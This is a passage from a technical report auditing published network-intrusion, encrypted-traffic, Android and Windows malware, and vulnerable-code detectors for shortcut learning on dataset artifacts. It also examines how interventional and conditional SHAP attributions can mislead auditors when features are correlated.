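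Repeatedly removing fields could not have eliminated this artifact. When a packet is missing, all its bits are −1, including its TCP options, so any field left in the data would still show that the packet was missing.

### Kitsune and the volume of Mirai traffic

Kitsune's neural networks train only on normal traffic, learning to reconstruct 115 statistics computed from the packet stream. The detector treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an attack. Its developers tested it on recorded traffic from Mirai, malware that infects internet-connected devices, scans for more victims and floods targets with traffic. Jacobs and colleagues reproduced the result. The error reached about 6.9 on benign traffic and 14 during the attack.

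A surrogate tree pruned to three branches reproduced Kitsune's scores with an R² of 0.94. Both splits used packet counts, one over about a minute and the other over 1.5 seconds. The recording has about 120,000 packets in 70 minutes of benign traffic and 640,000 in the 50 minutes with the attack, so the average packet rate is about 7.5 times higher during the attack. The makers of the recording had combined a rapid scan of the local network with a flood against an outside server.

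To check the explanation, Jacobs and colleagues spread out the scanning packets so that traffic stayed below a randomly varying limit, for example between 10 and 50 packets per second. Kitsune's error fell as they lowered the limit, eventually to the level of benign traffic. The edit also caused Kitsune to give high errors to some benign packets, probably because it changed the packet counts that Kitsune's statistics depend on.

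Arp and colleagues had already found that a boxplot rule using one feature, which flags values far outside the usual range, performed about as well as Kitsune on the Mirai recording. Together, the two results are convincing evidence that this recording can't show whether Kitsune does more than measure traffic volume.

The Kitsune results are weaker evidence of a shortcut in the sense used in this report. Kitsune was trained without attacks, so it could not have learned which properties of the recording went with the attack label. A flood does raise traffic volume, but the rise in this recording is unrealistically sharp, which makes the test too easy. Jacobs and colleagues limit their conclusion to Mirai and say that Kitsune may detect other attacks well if trained on representative data.

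### When removing features costs nothing

In both the VPN and nPrint audits, removing the features that the surrogate tree ranked highest caused little or no loss in performance. Both detectors had many shortcuts, but an auditor who stopped after this test might have concluded that they had none. Jacobs and colleagues retrained the nPrint model after each removal, so only the VPN test shows that the original detector was already using other features.

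Jacobs and colleagues turn this into a general rule. If an auditor removes the most important features, retrains the model, and finds accuracy essentially unchanged, they consider that a strong indication of spurious correlations, to be confirmed by analysing the features.

That rule is too strong, because genuine signals can also be redundant. A traffic flood raises the packets per second, bytes per second and total packet count, and it shortens the gaps between packets. A detector that loses packets per second can use the gaps instead and perform just as well, even though all of these features reflect the attack. An auditor therefore can't tell from an unchanged score whether the redundant features are artifacts or real signals. The case against nPrint was convincing because Jacobs and colleagues knew where the attackers' machines were and how the scans had been cut to one packet. They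 didn't trace the TCP option bits in the same way, so the 0.990 alone shows only redundancy.

A feature can also be removed without hurting performance because it adds nothing to the other features. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ranked 22 packet fields by importance, using four methods with three random seeds each, and counted how often each field came in the top five. In a dataset of encrypted visits to websites, the destination address was in the top five in eight of the 12 rankings, but the classifier scored 0.4 points higher when retrained without it. The source address was in the top five in 11 rankings, and removing it lowered the classifier's score by 22.4 points.

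Yu and colleagues also found an artifact that removing a feature would not reveal. In a dataset of VPN traffic, removing the destination port lowered the score by 0.1 points. But the Macro-F1 of a model trained on the port alone fell by 48 points when they kept all packets from the same connection in either the training set or the test set. The model had mostly been using the port to identify individual connections, and other fields could be used for that just as well.

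When removing a feature doesn't change a detector's score, the auditor should find out which features the detector relies on instead and ask the same questions about where each one comes from. If several have a common cause, such as the attacker's operating system, it makes more sense to remove them together, or to change the cause by recording the attack from another machine.

### Pre-trained models for encrypted traffic

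Many newer traffic classifiers have designs based on language models. Engineers first train them to fill in hidden bytes in large amounts of unlabelled traffic, then fine-tune them on labelled examples. Most tests measure how well they identify the app or website that produced some encrypted traffic, although one common dataset, USTC-TFC, also includes traffic from ten malware programs.

The Trustee team has since examined two of these models, ET-BERT and YaTC. In the editorial *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) count nine models from eight papers, including the four audited above, and judge none of them credible. They traced the problems in each case to the training data. They found the papers through an informal search for studies they could reproduce, so the failure rate of nine out of nine is not an estimate for the whole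 field. They also accept that a decision tree can't imitate every model well, and that a suspicious-looking rule may be a legitimate strategy experts had not thought of.

#### Recognising the connection

*ET-BERT* (2022) reports 97.4% accuracy at identifying which of 120 websites a single packet belongs to. Its developers had removed the IP header and port numbers, which they expected to bias the model. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) found in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* that the model could still recognise a connection in other ways.

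TCP numbers the bytes that each side sends, starting from a random value. Packets from the same connection therefore have similar sequence and acknowledgment numbers, while packets from different connections almost never do. TCP timestamps group packets in much the same way. The ET-BERT paper split individual packets at random, so packets from one connection could land in both the training and the test set. The model could then match a test packet to training packets from the same connection and reuse their label.

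Zhao and colleagues randomised these fields in the test packets, and accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. When they also randomised them in the training data and retrained, accuracy recovered to 52.2%. They believe some leakage remained even then. When they kept each connection entirely within either the training set or the test set, accuracy was 28.0%, but they also discarded training packets to balance the websites, which probably lowered the score further. They also replaced ET-BERT's pre-trained weights with random ones before fine-tuning. Accuracy was 97.1%, so the pre-training contributed almost nothing on this test.

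A random forest could also switch to other header fields when the IP addresses were removed. With all header fields, it was 98.9% accurate on randomly split packets, and parts of the IP addresses dominated its importance scores. Without the addresses, it was still 92.6% accurate, and its most important features now included the TCP window size, TTL, and acknowledgment and sequence numbers.

#### How much the addresses matter

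Yu and colleagues made a similar comparison for IP addresses, using versions of the models whose input included them. The table shows their results alongside those of Zhao and colleagues. The first row gives accuracy and the others give Macro-F1, all in percent.

| Model and dataset | Fields altered | Original | Test data only | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT, 120 websites (Zhao and colleagues) | Sequence and acknowledgment numbers, timestamps | 97.4 | 19.5 | 52.2 |
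| ET-BERT, websites (Yu and colleagues) | IP addresses set to zero | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |
| YaTC, USTC-TFC (Yu and colleagues) | IP addresses set to zero | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| NetMamba, USTC-TFC (Yu and colleagues) | IP addresses set to zero | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the drop of 11 to 13 points from zeroing the addresses in YaTC and NetMamba mostly reflects a mismatch between training and test inputs, because retraining removes the drop. But the original models would face a similar mismatch on any network with new addresses. Replacing the addresses with different ones for each connection, instead of zeros, caused a similar drop (10 to 11 points). The loss therefore doesn't depend on zero being an impossible value, and the original models probably did use the addresses as a shortcut.

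Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) report the most extensive ablation in *SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers*. They ran 348 experiments on ET-BERT and YaTC with ten websites from each of two datasets, retraining the models each time. Randomising hardware addresses, IP addresses and ports lowered average accuracy from 0.96 to 0.51 for ET-BERT and from 0.90 to 0.62 for YaTC. These averages cover 12 ways of preparing the input, many of which the models' developers never proposed. With the developers' own preparation, randomising all the suspect fields lowered accuracy from 0.91 to 0.59 for ET-BERT and from 0.93 to 0.68 for YaTC.

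Their results also show why auditors should remove suspect fields together. ET-BERT averaged 0.63 in the settings where packets from one connection could end up in both training and test data, with addresses and ports already randomised. Randomising the fields that identify a connection lowered this average by about 0.06, and so did randomising the fields that vary with time. Randomising both groups lowered it by about 0.14, a little more than the sum of the separate drops. For YaTC, the separate drops were about 0.04 and 0.03, and the joint drop was 0.11.

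Some of ET-BERT's losses reflect the model's own limits more than the value of the removed fields. In one setting, with only the start of each flow as input, it fell to 0.10 without addresses and ports, the score expected from guessing among ten websites. YaTC scored 0.51 in the same setting, so the remaining input still held useful information, although YaTC also reads more bytes. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*. They kept whole connections together and found that ET-BERT's Macro-F1 on the 120 websites was 85.2% with addresses and ports but 60.0% without them. They then built ByteBERT, which has the same underlying network but reads single bytes instead of overlapping pairs. It reached 86.2% without addresses and ports. ET-BERT's 25-point loss therefore doesn't measure how much information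 is found only in those fields, because a loss after retraining always depends on what the retrained model can learn.

#### What the encrypted bytes contribute

Ablation gives little support to some developers' suggestion that these models find patterns in the encrypted data itself. Wickramasinghe and colleagues gave the models only the encrypted bytes as input, and ET-BERT scored 0.12 and YaTC 0.30. When they replaced every encrypted byte with the same constant, so that only the length of the data could differ, ET-BERT stayed at 0.12 and YaTC improved to 0.39. YaTC had evidently been using the length, and the encrypted content only added noise.

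Liu and colleagues traced much of the remaining signal to unencrypted traffic. Their best model, AlignTraffic, identified the websites with 90.4% accuracy from the first five packets of a connection, without addresses or ports. Accuracy fell to 61.1% when they shuffled the contents of the first packet, but only to 89.0% when they shuffled the other four. In this dataset, the first packet usually contains the server's half of the handshake that sets up encryption, and some of that half is unencrypted. This unencrypted data is probably a legitimate clue to which website a server hosts, but it could stop working when the site's operators reconfigure the server or move to another hosting company.

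## Audits of published malware and vulnerable-code detectors

The makers of network datasets usually stage the attacks themselves, whereas malware researchers collect files that other people made. Their malicious and benign files often come from different places and years, so the artifacts are traces of an app's market, release date or compiler. A single cause can affect thousands of features.

### Google Play and Chinese app markets

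*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* examined AndroZoo, an archive that then held more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. About 80% of the apps came from Google Play, but about 70% of those that ten antivirus programs flagged came from Chinese markets. Anyone who samples benign and malicious apps without looking at their origin will therefore mostly compare Google Play with Chinese markets.

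To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues built two datasets around the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. D1 adds 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets, Anzhi and AppChina, and D2 adds 1,000 from Google Play. At least ten virus scanners had flagged each malicious app. The researchers used a linear support vector machine, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. They trained it on two feature sets. DREBIN records properties such as permissions, system calls and web addresses, and OPSEQS records sequences of instructions in the app's code.

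| Measure | DREBIN, D1 | DREBIN, D2 | OPSEQS, D1 | OPSEQS, D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| F1 | 0.970 | 0.886 | 0.851 | 0.722 |

Accuracy barely changes because only one app in 11 is malicious. With the DREBIN features, missed apps rise from 36 to 154 per 1,000 malicious apps, and false alarms rise from about 32 to 64 per 10,000 benign apps. Total errors more than triple, but the detector still misclassifies only 2% of all apps.

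In D1, the address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most strongly towards a benign verdict. The address has nothing to do with whether an app is harmful, so the model had learned at least partly to recognise which market an app came from.

The fall in recall is weaker evidence, because D2 removes the artifact and also changes the malware. Google screens the apps in its store, so malware that gets in may be harder to recognise. OPSEQS uses instruction sequences, which contain no web addresses, yet its recall fell by 14.9 points, compared with 11.8 for DREBIN. Either the instructions also reveal the market, perhaps through the code libraries that developers in each country use, or the Google Play malware is harder to detect. Testing on benign apps from Chinese markets would separate the two explanations, since a detector that recognises the market should raise many false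 alarms on them, but neither dataset contains any.

### Is an app's origin a fair risk signal?

Whether a detector should use an app's market of origin depends on the detector's purpose, as with an attacker's address. A company that scans phones with apps from many markets could reasonably use origin, because some markets carry more malware than others. If Google uses the detector to vet submissions to its own store, every app has the same origin and only the D2 figures are relevant.

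But training on D1 would make that company's detector overestimate the risk of apps from Chinese markets, because every such app in D1 is malicious. Suppose 2% of apps on Google Play and 10% of apps in a Chinese market were malicious. An app from the Chinese market would then be five times as likely to be malicious, but 90% of apps there would still be harmless. If a scanner has a record of where an app came from, it can use measured malware rates for each market as a separate input, which is better than having the model guess the origin from text in the code.

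The address is also an unreliable clue. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) studied a different Android dataset with the same kind of features, and found play.google.com in 10.2% of malicious apps but only 0.89% of benign ones. Much of the difference came from one malware family, Airpush, in which 72.74% of apps contained the address. The same feature can therefore count towards a benign verdict in one dataset and a malicious verdict in another, which suggests that it doesn't measure risk.

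### Malware and benign apps from different years

Old malware is easy to get from published collections, whose makers rarely update them, and new benign apps are easy to download. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022) lists six detectors whose developers paired older malware with newer benign apps. The developers reported an accuracy or F1 of at least 0.96 for all six.

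Liu and colleagues investigated why Android malware detectors score so well. For each year from 2010 to 2020, they took 3,000 malicious apps from AndroZoo and added an equal number of benign apps. They rebuilt three published detectors, including the original DREBIN detector, a linear model in which each feature's attribution is its weight times its value. They also used Android's documentation to identify "added" features, which did not exist in earlier versions of Android, and "removed" features, which Google later deleted or advised developers to stop using.

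The table gives the DREBIN detector's accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation and the share of apps in each class that have an added feature among their ten highest attributions.

| Malware from | Benign apps from | Accuracy | Malware with an added feature in top ten | Benign apps with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% | 33% | 49% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% | 14% | 11% |
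| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% | 48% | 67% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% | 18% | 90% |

When the benign apps and the malware come from different years, added features dominate the explanations for whichever class is newer. For example, a component for showing Google's mobile ads, which dates from 2013, contributed an average of 0.92 to benign verdicts when the benign apps were newer and 0.59 to malware verdicts when the malware was newer. Whether the component is harmful doesn't depend on the years chosen, so the model was using it as an indicator of an app's age.

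Removed features are less informative, because even with matched years they reached the top ten for 83% of malware and 37% of benign apps. For example, Google discouraged use of the call that returns the phone's identification number from 2017, so the call is a sign of an old app, but malware also uses it to track phones. An auditor who found this call near the top of an explanation couldn't tell whether the model had learned the app's age or the tracking. Comparing explanations across datasets helps, because the call counted towards malware when the malware was older (0.44) and very slightly against it when the malware was newer (−0.03).

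The most convincing evidence comes from testing the models on data with the periods swapped. A model trained on old malware and new benign apps scored 14.2% on new malware and old benign apps, catching 4.9% of the malware and flagging about 77% of the benign apps. The model trained the other way round scored 9.7%. Both scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models were usually classifying apps by age rather than merely failing to recognise unfamiliar ones. They may still have learned something about behaviour, but not enough to outweigh age. Every test input was also a real app, so this test avoids the impossible inputs that masking can create.

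Dropping the features with known dates would not solve the problem. In one experiment with malware from 2010 and benign apps from 2020, only three of the ten features that counted most towards a benign verdict were on the list of added features. The other seven also mattered only when the benign apps were recent. A second detector, XMal, uses just 154 permissions and system calls but still reached 98.2% with old malware and new benign apps. Choosing apps from the same years is a more reliable remedy, though the 92.4% in the first row is probably still optimistic. Cross-validation there mixes the years, so the model trains on some apps newer than those it classifies.

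### Recognising particular malware families

Even when the years of the two classes match, a detector can rely on whichever malware families happen to be in the collection. Chow and colleagues investigated this while trying to explain why detectors get worse over time. They trained a linear model with DREBIN features on six months of apps and tested it on each later month in a dataset covering 2014 to 2018. To find the months worth studying, they trained a second model for each month, adding half of that month's apps to the training data. They then looked at the malware that only the second model caught.

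Most of it belonged to two families, Dnotua and Airpush. Dnotua did not appear in the first six months. For the missed Dnotua apps, the average attribution of googletagmanager.com, the address of a Google service for tracking and advertising, rose from 0.7 in the first model to 41.7 in the second. The attribution of a call that starts a background task rose from 0.6 to 34.0. Neither feature is malicious in itself, and the Google address also appears in nearly 40% of benign apps.

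They also checked this explanation by adding Dnotua apps from a later period to the original training data and retraining. Performance rose considerably, though some drops remained. The plotted test period includes the months those apps came from, so the improvement may look larger than it would on entirely new months.

In another experiment, they trained a separate model for each of the five largest families, using benign apps and that family's malware. The model trained on Revmob caught 100% of later Revmob apps but no Dnotua or Kuguo apps. Its two most important features were addresses belonging to Revmob, which are real evidence of that family but little help in finding others. A high average score could therefore come from a few common families with easily recognised addresses. Measuring recall for each family would reveal this, as measuring it for each attack type does in network data.

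Detectors can also perform differently on two datasets that cover the same period. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, compared two Android datasets commonly used in security research and found striking differences in how well detectors performed on them. A result obtained with matched years on one dataset may therefore not hold on another.

### Header bytes and empty space in Windows programs

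A Windows program file starts with a DOS header, kept for compatibility with a much older operating system. The COFF and optional headers follow, with information Windows needs to load the program. The rest of the file consists mainly of sections, and the .text section normally holds the compiled code.

MalConv is a neural network that detects Windows malware from a file's raw bytes. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) applied integrated gradients to a version that reads the first megabyte of each file. It was trained by the makers of EMBER, a widely used dataset for that task. They used an empty file, made up entirely of the network's padding symbol, as the reference input. They rejected a file of zero bytes because the network gave it a malware score of 20%.

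The COFF and optional headers had a larger total attribution than the other parts of the file, but the code section also had a large effect. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the network learned nothing meaningful from the code and data sections.

They were also concerned that bytes in the DOS header received attributions, since Windows uses only two values from it. They note that the other bytes are the same in every Windows program, and if so, those bytes can't be a shortcut. These attributions may instead come from the choice of reference, as with the page markers in the PDF detector, because every real byte differs from the padding symbol used as the reference.

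Perasso and colleagues used the same kind of reference to audit MalConv and BBDNN, a deeper network that reads only the first 100 kilobytes of each file. Both networks had been trained on EMBER. The audit computed attributions for 210 malicious and 210 benign files and squared them before summing them. The table gives the share for each part of the file, with the remainder in the last column.

| Network | Files | DOS header | Empty space | Code | Everything else |
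|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 4.9% | 25.7% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| MalConv | Malicious | 7.1% | 9.1% | 51.1% | 32.7% |
| BBDNN | Benign | 2.3% | 40.8% | 48.0% | 8.9% |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 2.7% | 11.2% | 55.3% | 30.8% |

About half of the total falls on the code, which contradicts the claim that MalConv almost ignores it. The COFF and optional headers have no separate column, but the remainder is too small for them to outweigh the code. The two studies may still be compatible, because Demetrio and colleagues added positive and negative scores, which can cancel out over a long code section. Squaring the scores prevents this.

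The figures for empty space are more worrying, but the sample makes them hard to interpret. All 210 benign files came from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation. Many probably went through the same build tools, which determine how much space is left between sections. The difference between benign and malicious files may therefore reflect Microsoft's own programs rather than benign software in general. The shares also depend on how many bytes each part contains, and the empty-file reference can assign attribution to empty space for the same reason it does to the DOS header.

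Data appended after the last section scored exactly zero, but that isn't evidence that the networks ignore such data. Most of the files were longer than one megabyte, so the appended data was cut off before either network could process it.

Retraining would be a better test of both suspected shortcuts. An auditor could overwrite the empty space in every file with the same value, train a new network and compare recall on programs from several publishers. For detectors that use tables of features, *EMBER2024* (2025) makes a similar test of the headers easier. Its feature format, which grew from 2,381 features to 2,568, adds every field of the DOS header and 13 fields from the optional header. An auditor can therefore drop each header's features as a group and retrain.

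### Packing, compilers and certificates

Packing compresses or encrypts a program and adds code that restores it when it runs. Malware authors use it to hide their code, but developers of benign software also pack programs, to protect intellectual property and prevent license abuse (Aghakhani, Gritti et al., *When Malware is Packin' Heat*). A detector that treats packing as malicious will raise false alarms on packed benign programs.

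In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) tested for this with six datasets, each containing 4,396 packed malicious programs and 4,396 benign ones. The share of benign programs that were packed rose from 0% to 100% across the datasets, in steps of 20 points. They trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on five samples of each mix and used Trustee to build a surrogate tree for each model.

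When none of the benign programs were packed, the top feature in four of the five runs was the text string "QQSV". It appeared in 69% of the benign programs and about 8% of the malicious ones. The letters are the bytes of four machine instructions that save values at the start of a function, and Mohammed and Zhang traced them to Microsoft's compiler. Packing hides those instructions, so their absence suggests that a program is packed, which in this mix is enough to predict that it is malicious.

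Once some benign programs were packed, the most important features were mostly byte sequences from digital certificates, which identify a program's publisher. This was still true when every program in both classes was packed, so removing the difference in packing had exposed another easy way to separate the classes. With 80% of the benign programs packed, for example, one such sequence appeared in 68% of benign programs and 6% of malicious ones.

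The certificate sequences that Mohammed and Zhang call artifacts may be real evidence that a program is benign, because legitimate companies often sign their software. The strength of that evidence depends on signing rates outside the dataset, which the study doesn't measure. The sequences show only that a certificate is present, not that it is valid. Since a security product can check the signature directly, there is little reason to rely on the byte sequences.

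They report that 85–90% of the top features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour, but this figure depends heavily on their hand labelling. They labelled instruction sequences such as "jump, move, push, push" as behaviour, but labelled "QQSV", which is also an instruction sequence, as an artifact. Either could be a common four-instruction sequence produced by the compiler. They also did not retrain the detectors without the certificate sequences, so it is unknown how much of the detectors' accuracy depended on them.

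The comparison with a second type of model, XGBoost, probably contains a copying error. For the mix without packed benign programs, the top features and importance scores listed for XGBoost are identical to TabNet's in all five runs, to three decimal places. Two such different models would be unlikely to produce the same numbers. The XGBoost results for the other mixes do differ from TabNet's, and certificate sequences again rank near the top.

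#### One feature on EMBER

Mohammed and Zhang also trained XGBoost on EMBER and concluded that it relied almost entirely on one feature at a time. In the first run, a measure of how random the bytes are had an importance of 1.0. In the second, the only important feature was whether the program imports GetDC, a Windows function for drawing on the screen. In the third, a count of web addresses had an importance of 0.77, and the frequency of one byte value had an importance of 0.23.

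These importance scores describe the surrogate trees and probably reveal little about XGBoost. A tree that uses only the presence of GetDC can divide programs into just two groups. Such a tree is unlikely to reproduce a detector with over 95% accuracy, and three detectors trained on the same kind of data are unlikely to each need a completely different feature. The trees were more likely too simple to imitate the detector. Their fidelity would show whether this is right, but Mohammed and Zhang don't report it. Training a model on GetDC alone would be another quick check. If its accuracy fell far below 95%, the detector must be using other features as well.

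There is good evidence that the mix of packed and unpacked programs affects which features separate the classes, but this experiment is not good evidence that detectors trained on EMBER rely on a single shortcut.

### Source code and VulDeePecker

VulDeePecker is a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in short pieces of C and C++ code. Arp and colleagues examined it using 39,757 pieces, of which 10,444 (26%) were labelled as containing a buffer error. A buffer is a fixed-size block of memory, and the typical error is writing more data into it than it can hold.

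The researchers read some of the code by hand and noticed that certain buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class. They then counted these sizes.

| Buffer size | Occurrences | Share in code without a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 75.7% |
| 32 | 116 | 99.1% |
| 100 | 6,364 | 67.8% |
| 128 | 26 | 92.3% |
| 1,024 | 100 | 96.0% |

About 74% of the pieces of code have no vulnerability, so sizes 3 and 100 are close to what we would expect by chance. Sizes 32, 128 and 1,024 are clearly unbalanced, but together they occur only 242 times. Even a model that used them perfectly could gain very little across nearly 40,000 pieces.

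Arp and colleagues then used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the ten most important tokens in each piece. A token here is a word, number or symbol. These tokens were in the top ten most often:

| Token | Share of pieces | Token | Share of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT1 | 70.8% | char | 38.8% |
| ( | 61.1% | ] | 32.1% |
| * | 47.2% | + | 31.1% |
| INT2 | 45.7% | VAR0 | 28.7% |
| INT0 | 38.8% | , | 26.0% |

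INT0, INT1 and INT2 stand for numbers, often buffer sizes. Arp and colleagues concluded from this, and from the prominence of brackets and commas, that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of artifacts.

The buffer sizes cannot support that conclusion. VulDeePecker's preprocessing replaces every number with one of these generic tokens before training, so the network cannot distinguish a buffer of 32 from one of 100. Arp and colleagues describe this replacement as a separate problem, because it can make it impossible to tell whether the code is vulnerable. The sizes could still matter indirectly. For instance, if buffers of 32 mostly appear in code written from one template, the network might recognise other parts of the template.

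The number tokens may carry legitimate information. In Arp and colleagues' example, a buffer of size 10+1 becomes one of size INT0 + INT1, and each number keeps its token throughout the piece of code. The network can therefore detect that a program reserves INT0 bytes but copies INT0 + INT1, which is a real buffer error. The plus sign would then have a legitimate role too.

Brackets could also reach the top ten this often by chance. VulDeePecker cuts each piece to 50 tokens, so the top ten make up a fifth of a full-length piece. If a piece contains four opening brackets, ten tokens picked at random would include at least one of them 60% of the time, close to the 61.1% in the table. To show that brackets matter more than other tokens, an auditor would have to compare these shares with how often each token occurs, separately for vulnerable and safe code.

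The comparison with simpler models is better evidence. Arp and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on groups of three consecutive tokens. At a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, it found 96.3% of the vulnerable pieces, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker, with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. A set of standard models chosen by automated software found 89.4%. The linear model ignores the order of the groups, so most of this dataset can be classified without following how data moves through a program. VulDeePecker probably does something similar, as Arp and colleagues suggest, but the comparison doesn't test that.

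The missing numbers also allow a more direct test for shortcuts. An auditor could have programmers read the preprocessed code and pick out the pieces where nobody could tell whether the buffer is large enough. If VulDeePecker still classified those pieces much better than chance, it would have to be using something other than the buffer error. The auditor could then look for the source of that information in how the dataset's makers wrote or collected the code.

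## When features are correlated

An artifact usually affects more than one feature. An attacker's operating system affects the time-to-live, the TCP options and the source ports of every packet, and an app's market affects its libraries as well as its web addresses. When features are correlated like this, the values that SHAP substitutes for missing features can determine which features look important.

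### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

*Interventional* SHAP keeps the known features at their values in the explained file and draws the missing ones from background data, ignoring any relationship between the two. *Conditional* SHAP draws the missing ones only from records that match the known features. For a set S of known features, the two values are

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ] (interventional)

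v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ] (conditional).

Some papers call the first version marginal or off-manifold, and the second observational or on-manifold.

Suppose a detector uses only feature B. It gives one file a score of 0.9, and its average score is 0.5, so the attributions for that file must add up to the difference, 0.4. The data also contain feature C, an exact copy of B that the detector ignores.

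With interventional SHAP, B is still drawn at random when only C is fixed, so the expected output stays at 0.5. C gets 0 because it never changes the output, and B gets 0.4. With conditional SHAP, C determines B, so fixing C alone raises the expected output to 0.9. Whichever column comes first in the order gets the whole 0.4, and the other gets 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.2.

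A column can get credit without being an exact copy. Suppose the average output is 0.8 for files with this file's value of R. Under conditional SHAP, R gets 0.3 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after B, which averages 0.15. B gets 0.4 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after R, which averages 0.25.

| Columns in the data | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| B only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
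| B and one exact copy | B 0.4, copy 0 | 0.2 each |
| B and three exact copies | B 0.4, copies 0 | 0.1 each |
| B and the imperfect proxy R | B 0.4, R 0 | B 0.25, R 0.15 |

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, but their Kernel SHAP software uses the interventional one because it is much easier to compute. Tree SHAP is also interventional when the auditor supplies background records. Its default version, which uses the record counts stored in the trees, is neither. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, show that the default version's results don't approach either value, even on very large datasets. They also built two trees that compute exactly the same function but get different feature rankings from this version. An audit that reports only "SHAP" for a tree ensemble therefore doesn't specify which version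 it used, and that choice can change the result.

### How each version can mislead an auditor

Conditional SHAP can lower a shortcut's rank. If six timestamps carry the same information and together account for 0.4 of an output, each scores about 0.067 and ranks below an ordinary feature with a score of 0.1.

It can also give credit to a feature that the detector doesn't use. Let B be a high connection rate and C the attacker's address, in a dataset where every attack has a high rate and comes from the same machine. If the detector responds only to the rate, as its builders intended, the address still gets half the credit.

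This problem gets worse as detectors improve. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that as a model approaches the best possible predictor, its conditional scores come to depend only on how well the features predict the label. If a dataset contains a strong artifact, that artifact will therefore have a high conditional score for nearly any accurate detector, whether or not the detector uses it.

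Interventional SHAP has a different weakness because it tests the detector on records that could not exist. Suppose an attacker's IP and MAC addresses appear together in half of the records and never separately. A detector outputs 0.9 when both are present and 0.1 when both are absent. The training data had no records with only one of the addresses, and on such records the detector happens to output 0.9 if an unrelated feature U is yes and 0.1 if U is no. If U is yes in half of the records, independently of the addresses, then for an attack with both addresses and U = yes, the interventional scores are 0.167 for each address and 0.067 for U. U gets a sixth of the credit even though it doesn't affect the output for any real record.

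Frye and colleagues measured how often such errors occur in a simulated outlier detector, similar in purpose to an intrusion detector that flags unusual traffic. Each record had 20 features that normally agreed with one another, apart from some noise. In the 1% of records that were outliers, the first five features disagreed with the rest. The detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. Interventional SHAP failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest, while conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Interventional SHAP mixes values from different records, which breaks the agreement between features, so the calculation itself had created outliers.

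A feature can also score zero under interventional SHAP while the model gets the same information from other features. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict income from census data, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, but the interventional score for sex fell to zero, evidently because the other columns carried enough of the same information. Similarly, a detector that doesn't use the address column may still identify the attacker's machine by its time-to-live and source ports.

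### Four lemmas about malware detectors

Mohseni and colleagues apply these objections to detectors for Windows programs, and prove a lemma for each:

1. *Unrealistic combinations.* If groups of features are statistically dependent, interventional SHAP evaluates the detector on inputs that are distributed differently from real files.
2. *Dilution.* If m columns each reveal the same underlying fact and the detector uses only one of them, conditional SHAP gives each column 1/m of the credit.
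3. *Proxy credit.* If a detector uses B but not R, conditional SHAP gives R half of the difference between the average output for files with this value of R and the overall average.
4. *Changing signs.* R's score can be positive on one dataset and negative on another, even though the detector is the same.

The dilution result holds because the first of the m columns to become known reveals everything and so gets all the credit, and each column comes first in 1/m of the orders. The fourth lemma follows from the third. If, in another dataset, files with this value of R averaged 0.4 instead of 0.8 and the overall average were still 0.5, R's score would be −0.05. This could easily happen in practice, since the address play.google.com is more common in benign apps in one Android collection and in malicious apps in another.

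The proofs are sound, but the first lemma is weaker than it may appear. Features in almost any dataset are somewhat dependent, so its condition nearly always holds. The lemma shows only that the inputs are unrealistic. The amount of distortion in the scores depends on how the detector behaves on those inputs. If the detector responds to a single feature, as in the first example, the scores are not distorted.

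### Dependence in the malware datasets

Mohseni and colleagues trained LightGBM and XGBoost on three datasets of Windows programs: EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS. All six detectors were accurate, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.953. (This is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random benign one.)

In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, byte frequencies, text strings and byte entropy (a measure of how random the bytes are) formed a correlated cluster, based on the average absolute correlation between groups of features. They were less correlated with the section and header features. The cluster is expected because packing a program changes all three of its feature groups.

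For EMBER-2024 they used a different measure, interaction information, which is the information two feature groups together give about the detector's prediction beyond what the groups give separately. The largest values, about 0.20 bits, were among the headers, imports, digital signatures and data directories (a table that tells Windows where to find parts of the file). They conclude that replacing one of these groups without changing the others would describe files that can't exist.

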